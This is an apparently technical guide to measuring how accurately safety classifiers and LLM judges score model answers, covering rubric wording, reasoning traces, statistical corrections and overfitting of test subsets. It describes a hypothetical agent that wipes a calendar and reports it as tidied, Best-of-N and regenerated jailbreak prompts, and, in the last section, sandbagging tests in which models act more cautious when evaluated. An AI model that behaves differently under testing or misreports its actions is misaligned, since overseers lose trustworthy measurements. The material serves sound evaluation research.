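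Four other scorers, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, then labelled a balanced selection of these answers. On average they did little better than chance. For direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from Gemma 27B. Changing the score at which an answer counts as harmful didn't solve the problem. For JailJudge, another of the four, the chance of scoring a harmful Llama answer above a harmless one was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack.

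This result doesn't necessarily contradict the 92% that Llama Guard 3 achieved in *Know Thy Judge*, because the two studies used very different answers. Here the researchers kept only the answers that StrongREJECT had flagged, which removed most plain refusals, the easiest answers to label. An ordinary run contains many plain refusals, so a scorer's overall accuracy would be much higher. But the failure rate is based on flagged answers, which the scorers handled badly. The study provides little evidence about misses, since nobody labelled the answers that StrongREJECT had passed as safe.

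False alarms become a larger problem when the evaluator tries each request many times. The Best-of-N attack can sample up to 10,000 answers to a request and counts as a success if the scorer flags any of them. In one comparison it looked like the most effective attack, but it was the least effective once the researchers accounted for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged answers to a request before concluding that the model has failed. The same caution applies when an evaluator repeats the items on grave harms.

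The warning sign is that the failure rate keeps rising with the number of attempts, but the flagged answers contain few quantities, names or steps. Reading 20 flagged answers is usually enough to notice this.

The researchers also ranked the 100 requests by how accurately the scorers labelled the answers. Average accuracy was 70% on the 41 easiest requests. On all 100, it was 57% according to the text and 53% according to a figure caption. A subset of the easiest requests would give a more reliable failure rate, but three in ten labels would still be wrong, and the subset would omit the harms that are hardest to recognize.

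### Style, length and format

A classifier trained mostly on direct instructions may miss the same content in another form. In the pancake test, the recipe could appear in a story about a grandmother who stirs two eggs into 200 g of flour. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite their 100 answers as stories, news reports and bullet points. People who labelled the new versions agreed with the old labels at least 99% of the time, so any large change in a classifier's results comes from the style.

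| Classifier | Misses, original | Misses, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |

Each cell rests on 50 answers, so a difference of 2 points is a single answer. Bullet points made little difference to any of the four scorers. The change for the HarmBench classifier, from 6 misses to 18, is too large to dismiss as a difference of one or two answers. If a developer used this classifier to compare two checkpoints and the newer one answered in a more literary style, the measured failure rate would fall even if the model gave away the same information.

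Answer length affected win rates less than people often assume. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's comparisons of two models, lengthening one model's answers without changing their meaning moved its win rate by about 2 points at most. Swapping the order of the two answers moved it by up to 29 points, so an evaluator who uses paired comparisons should run each pair in both orders.

To check whether style affects a scorer's labels, the evaluator can rewrite a few dozen labelled answers in another style and score them again. If a label changes but a person sees no change in content, the scorer got at least one version wrong. A low failure rate on this test is weaker evidence when someone had a reason to influence the scorer, because text can be written deliberately to sway it.

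### The wording of the rubric

In Zhang's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used twelve different instructions to judge six models' answers to all 400 HarmBench requests. The instructions all defined harm as specific information that would enable the harmful act. They differed in whether the judge had to assess each claim separately, whether they gave it the role of an expert, and how they were worded. Wording mattered most, and changed one model's measured failure rate by up to 20.1 percentage points even when the structure and role stayed the same.

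DeepSeek V3 was the least safe model under every wording of the instructions, but the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the wording. GPT-4.1's failure rate varied by only 2.1 points, so an evaluator can't assume that a stricter rubric raises every model's rate by the same amount.

Much of the variation came from copyright requests, where the failure rate ranged over 39.6 points. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the items, so they alone could move the overall rate by about 10 points. The range for chemical and biological requests was only 4.3 points, but that is still large relative to an average failure rate of 5.5%. Separate results for each category would show whether a change in the rubric affects the harms that matter most for a decision.

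The wording can also make one judge model look stricter than another. In a second experiment, GLM-5 labelled 14.2% of answers harmful on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 7.9%, but Zhang had given them different wordings. In the first experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 17% with the wordings that GLM-5 received, so GLM-5 was the more lenient judge when both had the same instructions.

Zhang had no human labels and so couldn't tell which rubric wording was most accurate. An evaluator can score a few hundred saved answers with two or three reasonable wordings. If the model passes with one and fails with another, a person needs to judge the borderline answers before the evaluator chooses a rubric.

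### Small judges and severe failures

A small judge may rank models well and still miss their worst answers. Gautam and colleagues had judges rate conversations on a five-level severity scale and used GPT-5's ratings as the reference. Of the conversations GPT-5 put in the two most severe levels, a judge with 4 billion parameters rated 44% as minor or acceptable. Judges with 35 and 122 billion parameters did so for about 10%, and GPT-5 itself did so for 4% on another run.

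In the pancake test, a judge might label a complete recipe as "some cooking advice". If the judge understates severity equally for every model, the ranking doesn't change, so Gautam and colleagues advise against choosing a judge by rank correlation. They look instead at the share of severe failures that the judge downgrades.

The evidence comes from eight scenarios in Norwegian, and GPT-5 may have made mistakes that the larger judges shared. The gap between 44% and 10% is still wide enough to rule out the smallest judge for grave harms. An evaluator who already has a large judge's labels for one model can run the small judge on the same answers and read every case that the large judge rated severe and the small judge rated lower.

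### New topics, languages and policies

A scorer can miss harm when a request uses terms that were not in its training data. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, wrote 194 English requests with slang or events from after July 2024, close to the end of their judges' training data. Without an explanation of the new term, no judge had an F1 score above about 67%. A short explanation in the judge's instructions raised the average score by 6 points and brought some smaller models close to GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Irrelevant explanations did not notably lower scores, so adding a glossary is a low-risk remedy.

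Changing what counts as unsafe is harder. Suppose a company's policy treats any discussion of alcohol as unsafe, and the model recommends a wine. The judge can recognize that wine is alcohol, but it was trained to treat such an answer as harmless. Alloula and colleagues tested 13 judges and found that their labels mostly didn't follow a policy that differed from the judge's built-in standard of safety. In most of these tests the judges labeled users' requests, but the researchers report the same pattern for models' answers.

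An evaluator with an unusual policy can test whether the judge follows it by reversing one rule in the instructions and scoring the same items again. If the evaluator changes "alcohol is unsafe" to "alcohol is safe", the labels on the items about alcohol should change. If they stay the same, the judge is not applying that rule.

Language is a further risk. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers train and test most judges on English. Checking labels by hand also gets harder with each language added. On *TRACE*, however, 17 of the 18 classifiers had higher F1 scores for final answers in Chinese than in English. This doesn't prove that the classifiers understand Chinese better, because F1 depends on the share of unsafe answers, which may differ between the two sets. Still, an evaluator should check each language instead of assuming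 which one will be worse.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models give the scorer two texts to consider. The final answer may refuse the pancake recipe after the reasoning has already listed the ingredients. *TRACE* contains 5,000 combinations of a request, a reasoning text and a final answer, in English and Chinese. Fourteen of the 18 classifiers did best on requests, less well on final answers and worst on reasoning texts. These are the F1 scores of four of them:

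| Classifier | Requests | Final answers | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88% | 86% | 84% |
| WildGuard | 86% | 70% | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73% | 66% | 63% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 67% | 63% | 51% |

WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 had F1 scores of 93% and 92% in *Know Thy Judge*. The share of unsafe answers was similar in that study and *TRACE*, at 45% and 50%, so it can't explain much of the drop in *TRACE*. The newer answers and the attacks in the requests probably made the task harder. The reference labels may also account for part of the drop, since *TRACE* relied mainly on a majority vote of three large language models. If those models' labels reflect a different definition of harm from Llama Guard's, some of Llama Guard's apparent errors are differences in definition.

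The evaluator has to decide in advance whether unsafe reasoning counts as a failure. It should count if users can read the reasoning. If they can't, the evaluator should remove the reasoning before scoring, because a model that considers a harmful request in detail and then refuses may otherwise look as if it complied.

### Cut-off answers and missing labels

Most evaluations limit the length of an answer. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the limit includes a reasoning model's thinking, and the model uses 900 tokens to think, only 124 remain for the answer. The pancake recipe might stop after "First, you will need". A judge would probably label this safe, while a phrase list would label it unsafe because it contains no refusal. Neither label describes what the model would have written with more room.

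Answers cut off by the length limit are easy to detect automatically. Many have exactly the maximum length or end mid-sentence, and the service that runs the model often reports that the limit ended the answer. The evaluator should rerun those items with a higher limit and should not treat a cut-off or blank answer as evidence of safety.

The scorer can also fail to return a label. In Zhang's main experiment, 4.6% of the judgments were unreadable. Of the 169 models that completed Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' whole suite, 35 had at least one item without a valid label because the judge had failed. These gaps may not be random, in which case ignoring them can bias the results. For example, if a model gives 8 unsafe answers out of 100 and the judge declines to assess 4 of those 8, dropping the missing labels makes the model's failure rate 4 out of 96, or 4.2%, instead of 8%.

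### Different labels on repeated runs

A judge may give the same answer two different labels, even at temperature zero. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant saw 5.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts change between runs, 4.2% of Llama 3 70B's and none of Mixtral 8x7B's. They attribute the changes partly to the software that runs the models, which groups incoming requests differently each time and so produces tiny numerical differences. These can change the label when the judge is almost undecided, as it might be about a pancake answer that names the ingredients but not the quantities.

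The changes largely cancelled out over many comparisons, and no model's win rate moved by more than 0.6 points. They are less likely to cancel out on a small subset. If 4% of the labels change on a subset of 50 items, that is only two labels, but they can move the failure rate by 4 points if both change in the same direction.

To separate this effect from changes in the tested model, the evaluator should save the model's answers and score them twice. If the labels for certain items keep changing, the rubric is probably unclear about those items. Taking the majority label from three runs makes the labels steadier but doesn't fix an unclear rubric.

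### The judge's own family

A judge may rate models from its own developer more favourably, perhaps because they share training data or a similar style. There is little evidence about this bias in safety evaluations. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant list it as a possible influence on their results but didn't measure it.

Zhang's results contain no obvious case of a judge favouring its own answers. As judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled between 4.8% and 21.9% of its own answers harmful, depending on the wording, and between 3.2% and 5.2% of GPT-4.1's. Without human labels, however, we can't tell whether the rate for its own answers should have been even higher.

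Using judges from two developers can reveal whether they favor their own developer's model. In a constructed example, developer A's judge gives A's model a failure rate of 4% and B's model 6%, while B's judge gives them 7% and 5%. Each judge gives its own developer's model the lower failure rate. A difference in overall strictness alone would not reverse the order. A person should then label the answers on which the two judges disagree.

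### Harm in an agent's actions

An agent can do something harmful and describe it in harmless words. Suppose an agent asked to tidy a calendar deletes every appointment and replies, "Done! Your calendar is nice and tidy." A scorer that reads only the reply would miss the damage. It could also record harm that never happened, if an agent announces a harmful step but doesn't carry it out.

The studies in this section tested judges on requests, answers, reasoning and conversations, so their accuracy figures don't apply to agents' actions. For many agent tasks, a simple program is a better scorer than a language model. The program can compare the calendar before and after the run, or check whether the agent sent a forbidden email. When the harm depends on context, the judge needs the full record of tool calls and their results. To catch errors, the evaluator can look for runs in which the agent's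 reply doesn't match the record.

### Several judges, and what to read by hand

A panel of judges helps if its members make different mistakes. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant combined three judges, two of which had opposite biases about the order of answers. The majority vote was less sensitive to superficial changes than most single judges, although apologies still affected it. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously on some requests and were consistently wrong. When all the other judges had mislabelled an answer, one judge's accuracy fell to 17%. Agreement within a panel therefore doesn't replace a comparison with human labels.

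A suitable starting point depends on the items:

| Items | First scorer | Answers that need a second look |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Program that checks the chosen option | Answers without a clear choice |
| Plain harmful requests | Trained classifier | Long refusals and unusual styles |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | Language model with a rubric | Partial or evasive answers |
| Jailbreaks | Large language model with a rubric | All flagged answers, and a sample of the rest |
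| Grave harms | Large language model with a rubric | All answers except short, plain refusals |
| Agent tasks | Program that checks the actions | Runs where the reply and the record disagree |

A small subset makes it practical for a person to check the answers the scorer flags. If the scorer flags 5% of answers, a person has ten to read on a 200-item subset and 500 on a 10,000-item suite. Running fewer items also saves money, and evaluators can often spend part of it on a better judge.

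Before comparing the subset's result with an old full-suite result from a cheaper scorer, the evaluator should use the better judge to rescore the saved answers from the full run, or at least a random sample of them.

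## Measuring scorer error and correcting the score

A scorer that did well in a published test may do worse on a new model's answers, so the evaluator needs human labels for a sample of answers from the actual run. Two numbers describe the scorer's errors. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly unsafe answers that the scorer flags, so a sensitivity of 0.80 means it misses 20% of them. *Specificity* is the share of truly safe answers that it labels safe, so a specificity of 0.98 means it wrongly flags 2% of them.

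### Drawing and labelling the sample

1. Score the whole run and divide the answers by model, category of harm and the scorer's verdict.
2. Draw answers at random from every group, taking a larger share of the flagged ones.
3. Shuffle the answers and hide the verdict and the model's name, since a person who knows that the scorer flagged an answer may look for reasons to agree.
4. Have people label the answers using the scorer's rubric, with a rule set in advance for settling disagreements.
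5. Weight each label by the number of answers it represents.
6. Report false alarms and misses separately for each model.

Here is a constructed example for one model with 4,000 answers:

| | Answers | Labelled by people | Found unsafe | Weight | Estimated unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 60 | 18 | 2 | 36 |
| Not flagged | 3,880 | 194 | 1 | 20 | 20 |

The estimated failure rate is 56/4,000, or 1.4%. The scorer's sensitivity is 36/56, or 64%, and its specificity is 97.9%. Without the weights, the scorer would seem to catch 18 of 19 unsafe answers, a sensitivity of 95%.

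The unflagged answers need a reasonable share of the labels because each labeled one carries a large weight. If people had found a second miss, the estimated sensitivity would have dropped to 47%. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) similarly sets a minimum sampling probability because very unlikely draws get very large weights and make the estimate unstable.

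People make mistakes too. If they call 1% of safe answers unsafe, a true failure rate of 1% looks like nearly 2%, and the corrections below won't remove that error.

### How scorer errors distort a low failure rate

If *p* is the true failure rate, the scorer reports on average

observed rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

With *p* = 1%, a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, the observed rate is 0.80% + 1.98%, or about 2.8%. Safe answers outnumber unsafe ones 99 to 1, so about 71% of the flags are false alarms even though the scorer wrongly flags only 2% of safe answers.

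If sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model, and the scorer is better than chance, the ranking survives. It can reverse if they differ, as in this constructed example:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 1% | 2% |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Observed failure rate | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| Scorer's overall accuracy | 96.8% | 98.6% |

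Model A looks less safe even though it is safer. The error barely shows in the accuracy figures because most answers are safe. A program that labelled every answer safe would be 99% accurate on model A. Comparing a subset with the full suite wouldn't reveal the error either, since the same scorer labels both.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with a high agreement rate can still score models inaccurately. If a judge agrees with the correct labels on a share *r* of answers, its errors can shift a model's score by up to 1 − *r* in either direction. At 97% agreement, two models' true scores might have to differ by more than 6 percentage points before their order is certain. When failures are rare, the judge can overstate the failure rate by more than it can understate it. For a model with a true failure rate of 1%, missed failures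 can lower the observed rate by at most 1 percentage point, but false alarms can raise it by up to 3.

They also used GPT-4's answers, which were 84% accurate, as the answer key for MMLU. They graded Claude Sonnet and several invented models made by correcting more and more of Claude's mistakes. Better models ranked lower because each correct answer to a question GPT-4 had got wrong was counted as a mistake.

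### Solving for the true rate

An evaluator who knows the scorer's sensitivity and specificity can solve the formula for the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published this solution in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For model A, this gives (3.77% − 3%)/0.77 = 1.0%, and for model B (2.58% − 1%)/0.79 = 2.0%, so the models are back in the right order.

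In practice, the evaluator has to estimate both quantities from human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the standard error that results:

SE = √(*o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² × *s*₀(1 − *s*₀)/*m*₀ + *p*² × *s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*m*₁)/(*s*₀ + *s*₁ − 1)

Here *o* is the observed rate on *n* answers, *s*₀ is the specificity, estimated from *m*₀ safe answers, and *s*₁ is the sensitivity, estimated from *m*₁ unsafe ones. The earlier scorer had an observed rate of 2.8% on 4,000 answers. If people labelled 200 safe and 20 unsafe answers to measure its errors, the corrected rate would be 1.0%, with a standard error of 1.3 points. If the evaluator knew the sensitivity and specificity exactly, the standard error would be only 0.3 points. Nearly all the added uncertainty comes from the specificity, because an error in it affects the 99% of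 answers that are safe.

Lee and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the labels unevenly. In this example, their rule of thumb gives about 11 safe answers for every unsafe one, but it assumes the scorer is accurate enough for the observed rate to be close to the true rate. That isn't the case here, and minimizing the standard error directly gives a ratio of about 35 to 1.

The correction can also fail. If the observed rate is 1.5% and the estimated specificity is 0.98, the formula gives −0.6%. Lee and colleagues cut their confidence intervals off at 0, but an estimate of 0 obtained this way is not evidence that the model never fails. When sensitivity and specificity add to little more than 1, the scorer barely distinguishes safe from unsafe answers, and the formula divides by a number close to 0. If they add to 1.1, an error of 1 percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error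 of 10 points in the corrected rate.

### One set of error rates for several models

Because labels are expensive, an evaluator may want to measure the scorer's errors once and reuse the results for every model. If the evaluator used the average specificity of 0.98 for both A and B, the corrected rates would be 2.3% and 0.7%. The two models would still be in the wrong order, and the gap between them would grow from 1.2 points to 1.5.

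Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger error with real models. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions, but the uncorrected scores from Mistral Large, the judge, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49 points behind. The judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for Qwen but only 1.09 for Gemma. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

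Fiedler recommends reporting each model's sensitivity, specificity and their sum, with confidence intervals, and the difference between the models' sums. If that difference is clearly not zero, the evaluator shouldn't use the same error rates for both models. Sharing error rates can still mislead when the difference could be zero. This happened on mathematics questions, where correcting both models with the same error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two were nearly equal.

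A small sample can easily miss a difference that matters. The estimate of the 2-point gap in specificity between A and B would have a standard error of 1.4 points with 200 labelled safe answers per model, and 0.6 points with 1,000 per model.

Related answers add another source of uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs of review comments to correct a judge's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. It computed a confidence interval by resampling whole papers, since pairs from the same paper are related, and drawing new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity each time. A safety evaluator could do the same with groups of prompts that reword one request. The method still assumes, as the paper acknowledges, that the error rates are the same for all pairs.

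### Correcting with a labelled random sample

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. The evaluator draws answers at random from the same model's run, has people label them, and measures how far the scorer's failure rate is from theirs:

corrected rate = scorer's rate on the large set + (human rate − scorer's rate, both on the labelled sample)

It is the same kind of correction as AIPW, which Zhang and colleagues use to predict results on unseen items.

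In a constructed example, the scorer flags 3.0% of 4,000 answers. People label another 200 answers and find 3 unsafe (1.5%). The scorer flags 7 of the same 200 (3.5%), including 2 of the 3 that people found unsafe. The corrected rate is 3.0% + (1.5% − 3.5%) = 1.0%, with a standard error of about 1.2 points. The human labels alone give 1.5% with a standard error of 0.9 points, so adding the 4,000 scorer labels makes the estimate less precise in this case.

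The correction has to estimate the scorer's bias, and that estimate depends on the six answers where the scorer and people disagree (five false alarms and one miss). The human-only estimate depends on just three unsafe answers. When failures are rare and the scored set is large, the simple correction beats human labels only if more than half of the scorer's flags are correct, and here only 2 of 7 are.

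The labelled answers must come from the run that the evaluator wants to correct. Suppose the scorer has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98 on two models, and people have labelled answers only from the older one, which fails 10% of the time. The scorer reports 9.8% for that model, so the correction is +0.2 points. The new model has a true rate of 1%, but the scorer reports 2.8%, and the same correction raises this to 3.0%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because it allows the failure rate to differ between the labelled set and the set being corrected, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

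### Tuning the weight on the scorer

The evaluator can reduce the scorer's influence with a weight λ:

corrected rate = human rate + λ × (scorer's rate on the large set − scorer's rate on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the simple correction, and λ = 0 gives the human rate alone. The best λ is the covariance between the human and scorer labels, divided by the product of the scorer labels' variance and 1 + *n*/*N*, where *n* is the number of human labels and *N* is the size of the large set. In the example, λ is 0.27 and the corrected rate is 1.4%, with a standard error of 0.8 points, slightly smaller than with the human labels alone.

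But this λ depends heavily on the two unsafe answers that the scorer and people both found. It would be 0.13 if they had both found only one, and 0.41 if they had both found three. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that when the evaluator estimates λ from a small sample, the tuned correction can be less precise than human labels alone, and always is if the scorer's labels are unrelated to the human ones. An evaluator who has labelled an earlier run can use the λ from that run, because the estimate stays right on average for any λ chosen independently of the new labels.

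Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the three corrections in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. In large samples, the tuned version is the most precise, followed by the simple one and then Rogan-Gladen. They also tested the corrections on human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, with only 41 to 49 human labels per comparison. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for the tuned version, 35 to 44 for the simple one, and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen. Win rates in these comparisons were close to 50%, so these widths don't apply to rare failures.

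### How many labels a scorer can save

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on what any such correction can achieve. They assume that people label a random sample, that all labels are yes or no, and that the estimate has to be right on average. Under these conditions, no method can be more precise than the best-tuned correction, which makes each human label worth at most

1/(1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the ordinary correlation between the human and scorer labels. In the example, ρ is 0.42, so the 200 labels are worth at most about 244.

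They also proved that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge's agreement with the correct labels is at least 50% but no higher than the tested model's score. In that case, the judge can at best make the human labels as informative as twice as many labels, however many answers it scores. The result is meant for new models that outperform their judges, on tasks where judging is about as hard as answering.

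Dorner and colleagues list safety benchmarks among the cases their theory covers, and these benchmarks easily meet its condition. The model's score is its share of safe answers, so the limit of two applies whenever the scorer makes at least as many mistakes as the model has failures. For a model that fails 1% of the time, this includes every scorer with an agreement rate of 50% to 99%, even if a person can easily recognize a harmful answer. The limit rises to ten if the scorer makes a fifth as many mistakes as the model has failures, which for this model would take 99.8% agreement.

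In the paper's experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a chatbot test, the gain stayed below a factor of two, except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Judges that gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels did somewhat better, but the gain for the strongest models was still below two.

Later work relaxes the assumptions, with modest gains so far. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) accepts a small bias to reduce random error. It estimates the failure rate and the scorer's error rates together, keeping the error rates within ranges that the human labels make plausible. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. Estimating separately for answers on which the judge was more or less confident reduced it by up to about 30%.

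However, the plausible ranges are wide when there are few failures. If people find three unsafe answers and the scorer catches two of them, the range for sensitivity under the default setting is about 35% to 84%.

### Labels for rare failures

The limit of two also assumes that every answer has the same chance of getting a human label, so labelling a larger share of the flagged answers can do better. The table shows how many labels the evaluator needs for a standard error of a quarter of the true rate, for example 0.25 percentage points at a rate of 1%. These numbers assume a sensitivity of 0.80, a specificity of 0.98 and a very large number of scored answers.

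| True failure rate | Human labels alone | Random sample, tuned correction | More labels for flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 300 | 150 | 100 |
| 1% | 1,600 | 1,200 | 510 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 15,500 | 5,200 |

The tuned correction needs 1 − ρ² times as many labels as human labeling alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses the correlation ρ to plan sample sizes. At a failure rate of 0.1%, almost all flags are false alarms, so ρ² is only 0.03 and the scorer saves only about 3% of the labels. Reducing false alarms would help considerably. At a failure rate of 1%, raising the scorer's specificity from 0.98 to 0.999 would cut the number of labels the tuned correction needs from 1,200 to about 460.

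In the last column, about 22% of the labels go to flagged answers, and the rest go to unflagged ones to look for misses. At a failure rate of 1%, only about one unflagged answer in 490 is unsafe, so most small samples will contain none. Suppose people had found nothing unsafe among the 194 unflagged answers they labeled in the 4,000-answer example at the start of this section. The estimated sensitivity would have been 100%. But at the 95% confidence level, up to 1.5% of all unflagged answers, or about 59, could still have been unsafe, and the true sensitivity could have been as low as 38%.

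Measuring a sensitivity of about 0.80 to within 10 points takes around 60 unsafe answers. At a failure rate of 1%, people would have to label about 6,000 random answers to find that many. A second, stricter scorer can shorten the search if people label most of the answers that only the stricter one flags, plus a random sample of those that neither scorer flags.

The evaluator can also mix in unsafe answers from a model without safety training and count how many the scorer catches. This takes far fewer labels, but the result applies only to that model's answers, which may be easier to recognize than the failures of a carefully trained model.

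## Using the subset repeatedly and deciding when to run the full suite

A development team may run the same short test on dozens of checkpoints and keep the one with the lowest failure rate. On average, that rate understates the checkpoint's true failure rate, even if the items are drawn at random and the scorer makes no mistakes, because the checkpoint with the lowest rate is often just the one that got luckiest on those items.

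### Choosing the best of many results

In a constructed example, 20 checkpoints all truly fail 5% of a large suite, and the team tests each on its own random draw of 100 items. A single result averages 5%, but the lowest of the 20 averages about 1.4%. In just over half of such comparisons, the best checkpoint shows one failure or none. The effect grows with the number of checkpoints and shrinks with the number of items:

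| Checkpoints compared | Average lowest result, 100 items each | Average lowest result, 400 items each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| 20 | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 2.5% |

Pass-or-fail tests have the same problem. A rule that allows up to two failures in 124 random items gives a model with a true failure rate of 5% about a 5% chance of passing. If a team applies the rule to 20 checkpoints with that failure rate, drawing new items each time, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

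Real checkpoints do differ, so part of the winner's advantage may be genuine. If the true failure rates average 5% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the sampling error with 100 items is about 2.2 points, and only about a sixth of the best checkpoint's apparent advantage is real.

The remedy is to choose a checkpoint first and then test it on a fresh random draw of items. Because the choice didn't depend on the new items, the new result is right on average. This no longer holds if checkpoints are rejected until a fresh draw gives a result the team likes.

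### How a fixed subset wears out

Giving every checkpoint the same items reduces the effect of luck. Successive checkpoints tend to fail the same items, so their results rise and fall together. If any two checkpoints' results have a correlation of 0.8, the lowest of the 20 results averages roughly 3% instead of 1.4%. An unlucky draw of items can still shift all 20 results in the same direction.

Training choices also start to fit the items in a fixed subset, a problem that fresh draws avoid. If a developer tries 30 changes to the training data and keeps those that lower the subset's failure rate, some of the changes it keeps will help with these 100 prompts and little else. This can happen even if nobody trains on the prompts, and it happens faster if the team reads the failed answers and writes training examples to correct them.

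Suppose a model fails 200 of the full suite's 4,000 items, including 5 of the 100 in the subset. The team fixes those five failures, and each fix also corrects five similar failures elsewhere in the suite. The subset's failure rate drops from 5% to 0%, while the full suite's drops from 5% to 4.25%.

To detect this, the evaluator can draw a second random subset at the start and keep it in reserve. Suppose the working subset later gives a failure rate of 1% and the reserve gives 4%. With 400 items in each subset, the standard error of that 3-point gap is 1.1 points, so the team has probably fitted its choices to the working items. With 100 items in each, the standard error is 2.2 points, and the gap could easily be chance.

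The evaluator should tell the team only whether there is a gap. If developers read failed answers from the reserve or use its results to choose between checkpoints, the reserve becomes a second working subset.

### Leaks into training data

Developers collect much of their training text from the web, which may include a published subset, discussions of its prompts, or other models' answers to them. A model can easily learn a small subset because a single web page can contain all of it. If a model truly fails 10% of a suite but has learned safe answers to 30 of the 50 items in a published subset, it will fail about 2 of the other 20, so its failure rate on the subset will be about 4%.

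Zhang and colleagues made the benchmark in *Jailbreak Distillation* easy to regenerate, partly because they were concerned about leaks. An evaluator can rerun the procedure with new attacks, other development models or a different random seed to get new prompts with little human work. The prompts also worked on 13 models that were not used to select them, some newer than the four development models.

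Their results don't show how much existing benchmarks have leaked. HarmBench's own requests got a harmful answer 18.4% of the time on average, less often than the new prompts, but that may be because they are mostly plain requests and the new prompts are attacks. The new prompts also reword HarmBench's published requests, so a model trained to recognize those requests could do well on every regenerated version. Evaluators therefore need new requests as well.

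Evaluators can test for a leak more easily if they plan for it before publication. They divide the items at random into two halves, publish one as a practice set and keep the other private. Both halves have the same expected difficulty, so without a leak, a later model should fail them equally often. If it fails 2% of 300 published items and 7% of 300 private ones, the gap is about three standard errors. With 100 items in each half, the same gap would be only 1.7 standard errors.

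A gap of this kind shows that the model does better on the published items, but not whether developers trained on them deliberately or collected them by accident. The absence of a gap is weaker evidence against contamination if the private items have passed through an outside company's service, since that company may have kept them.

### Checking for unusual answers

A model can also make a result misleading by behaving differently during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. In capability tests, this usually means hiding an ability. For refusals, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied models that act more cautiously than usual during a test and so look safer.

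Their first check, called person-fit, tests whether a set of answers is plausible under the IRT model. Suppose the IRT model predicts that an evaluated model with a certain ability will pass an easy item 95% of the time and a hard one 10%. The chance that it passes the easy item and fails the hard one is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. The chance of the reverse is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. Both patterns contain one failure, but the second is 171 times less likely. Many improbable results in one run suggest that something other than the evaluated model's usual level of safety affected the answers.

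To test this, the researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied to every item, only to the model's weakest harm category, or only to items with a trigger phrase. The check used 196 HarmBench items and flagged any run that was less plausible than the runs of 90% of ordinary models.

| Where the model was extra cautious | Runs flagged | Share |
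|---|---|---|
| Its weakest category | 28 of 31 | 90% |
| Items with a trigger phrase | 29 of 30 | 97% |
| Every item | 11 of 31 | 35% |

A model that is cautious throughout gives consistent answers, so it looks like an ordinary safe model. The second check therefore estimates the model's ability from 40 items and compares that estimate with an earlier one for the same model. This caught 84% of the runs in which the model was cautious on every item. Together, the two checks caught 94% to 97% of runs of each kind.

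These detection rates are uncertain. With 31 runs, a rate of 90% has a 95% interval of about 75% to 97%. The first check flags 10% of ordinary models by design. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues don't give a rate for the combination, but it must be at least as high. If 5 of 100 models were selectively cautious, the first check would flag about 4 or 5 of them, along with 9 or 10 ordinary models. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate a model further, but it doesn't show that the model is sandbagging.

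Comparing a model with its own earlier results is also difficult during training, because a checkpoint that has become much safer and one that only behaves more safely when tested both show a large shift in ability. The comparison works best when the model is not supposed to have changed, and it needs an earlier result from when the model was behaving normally.

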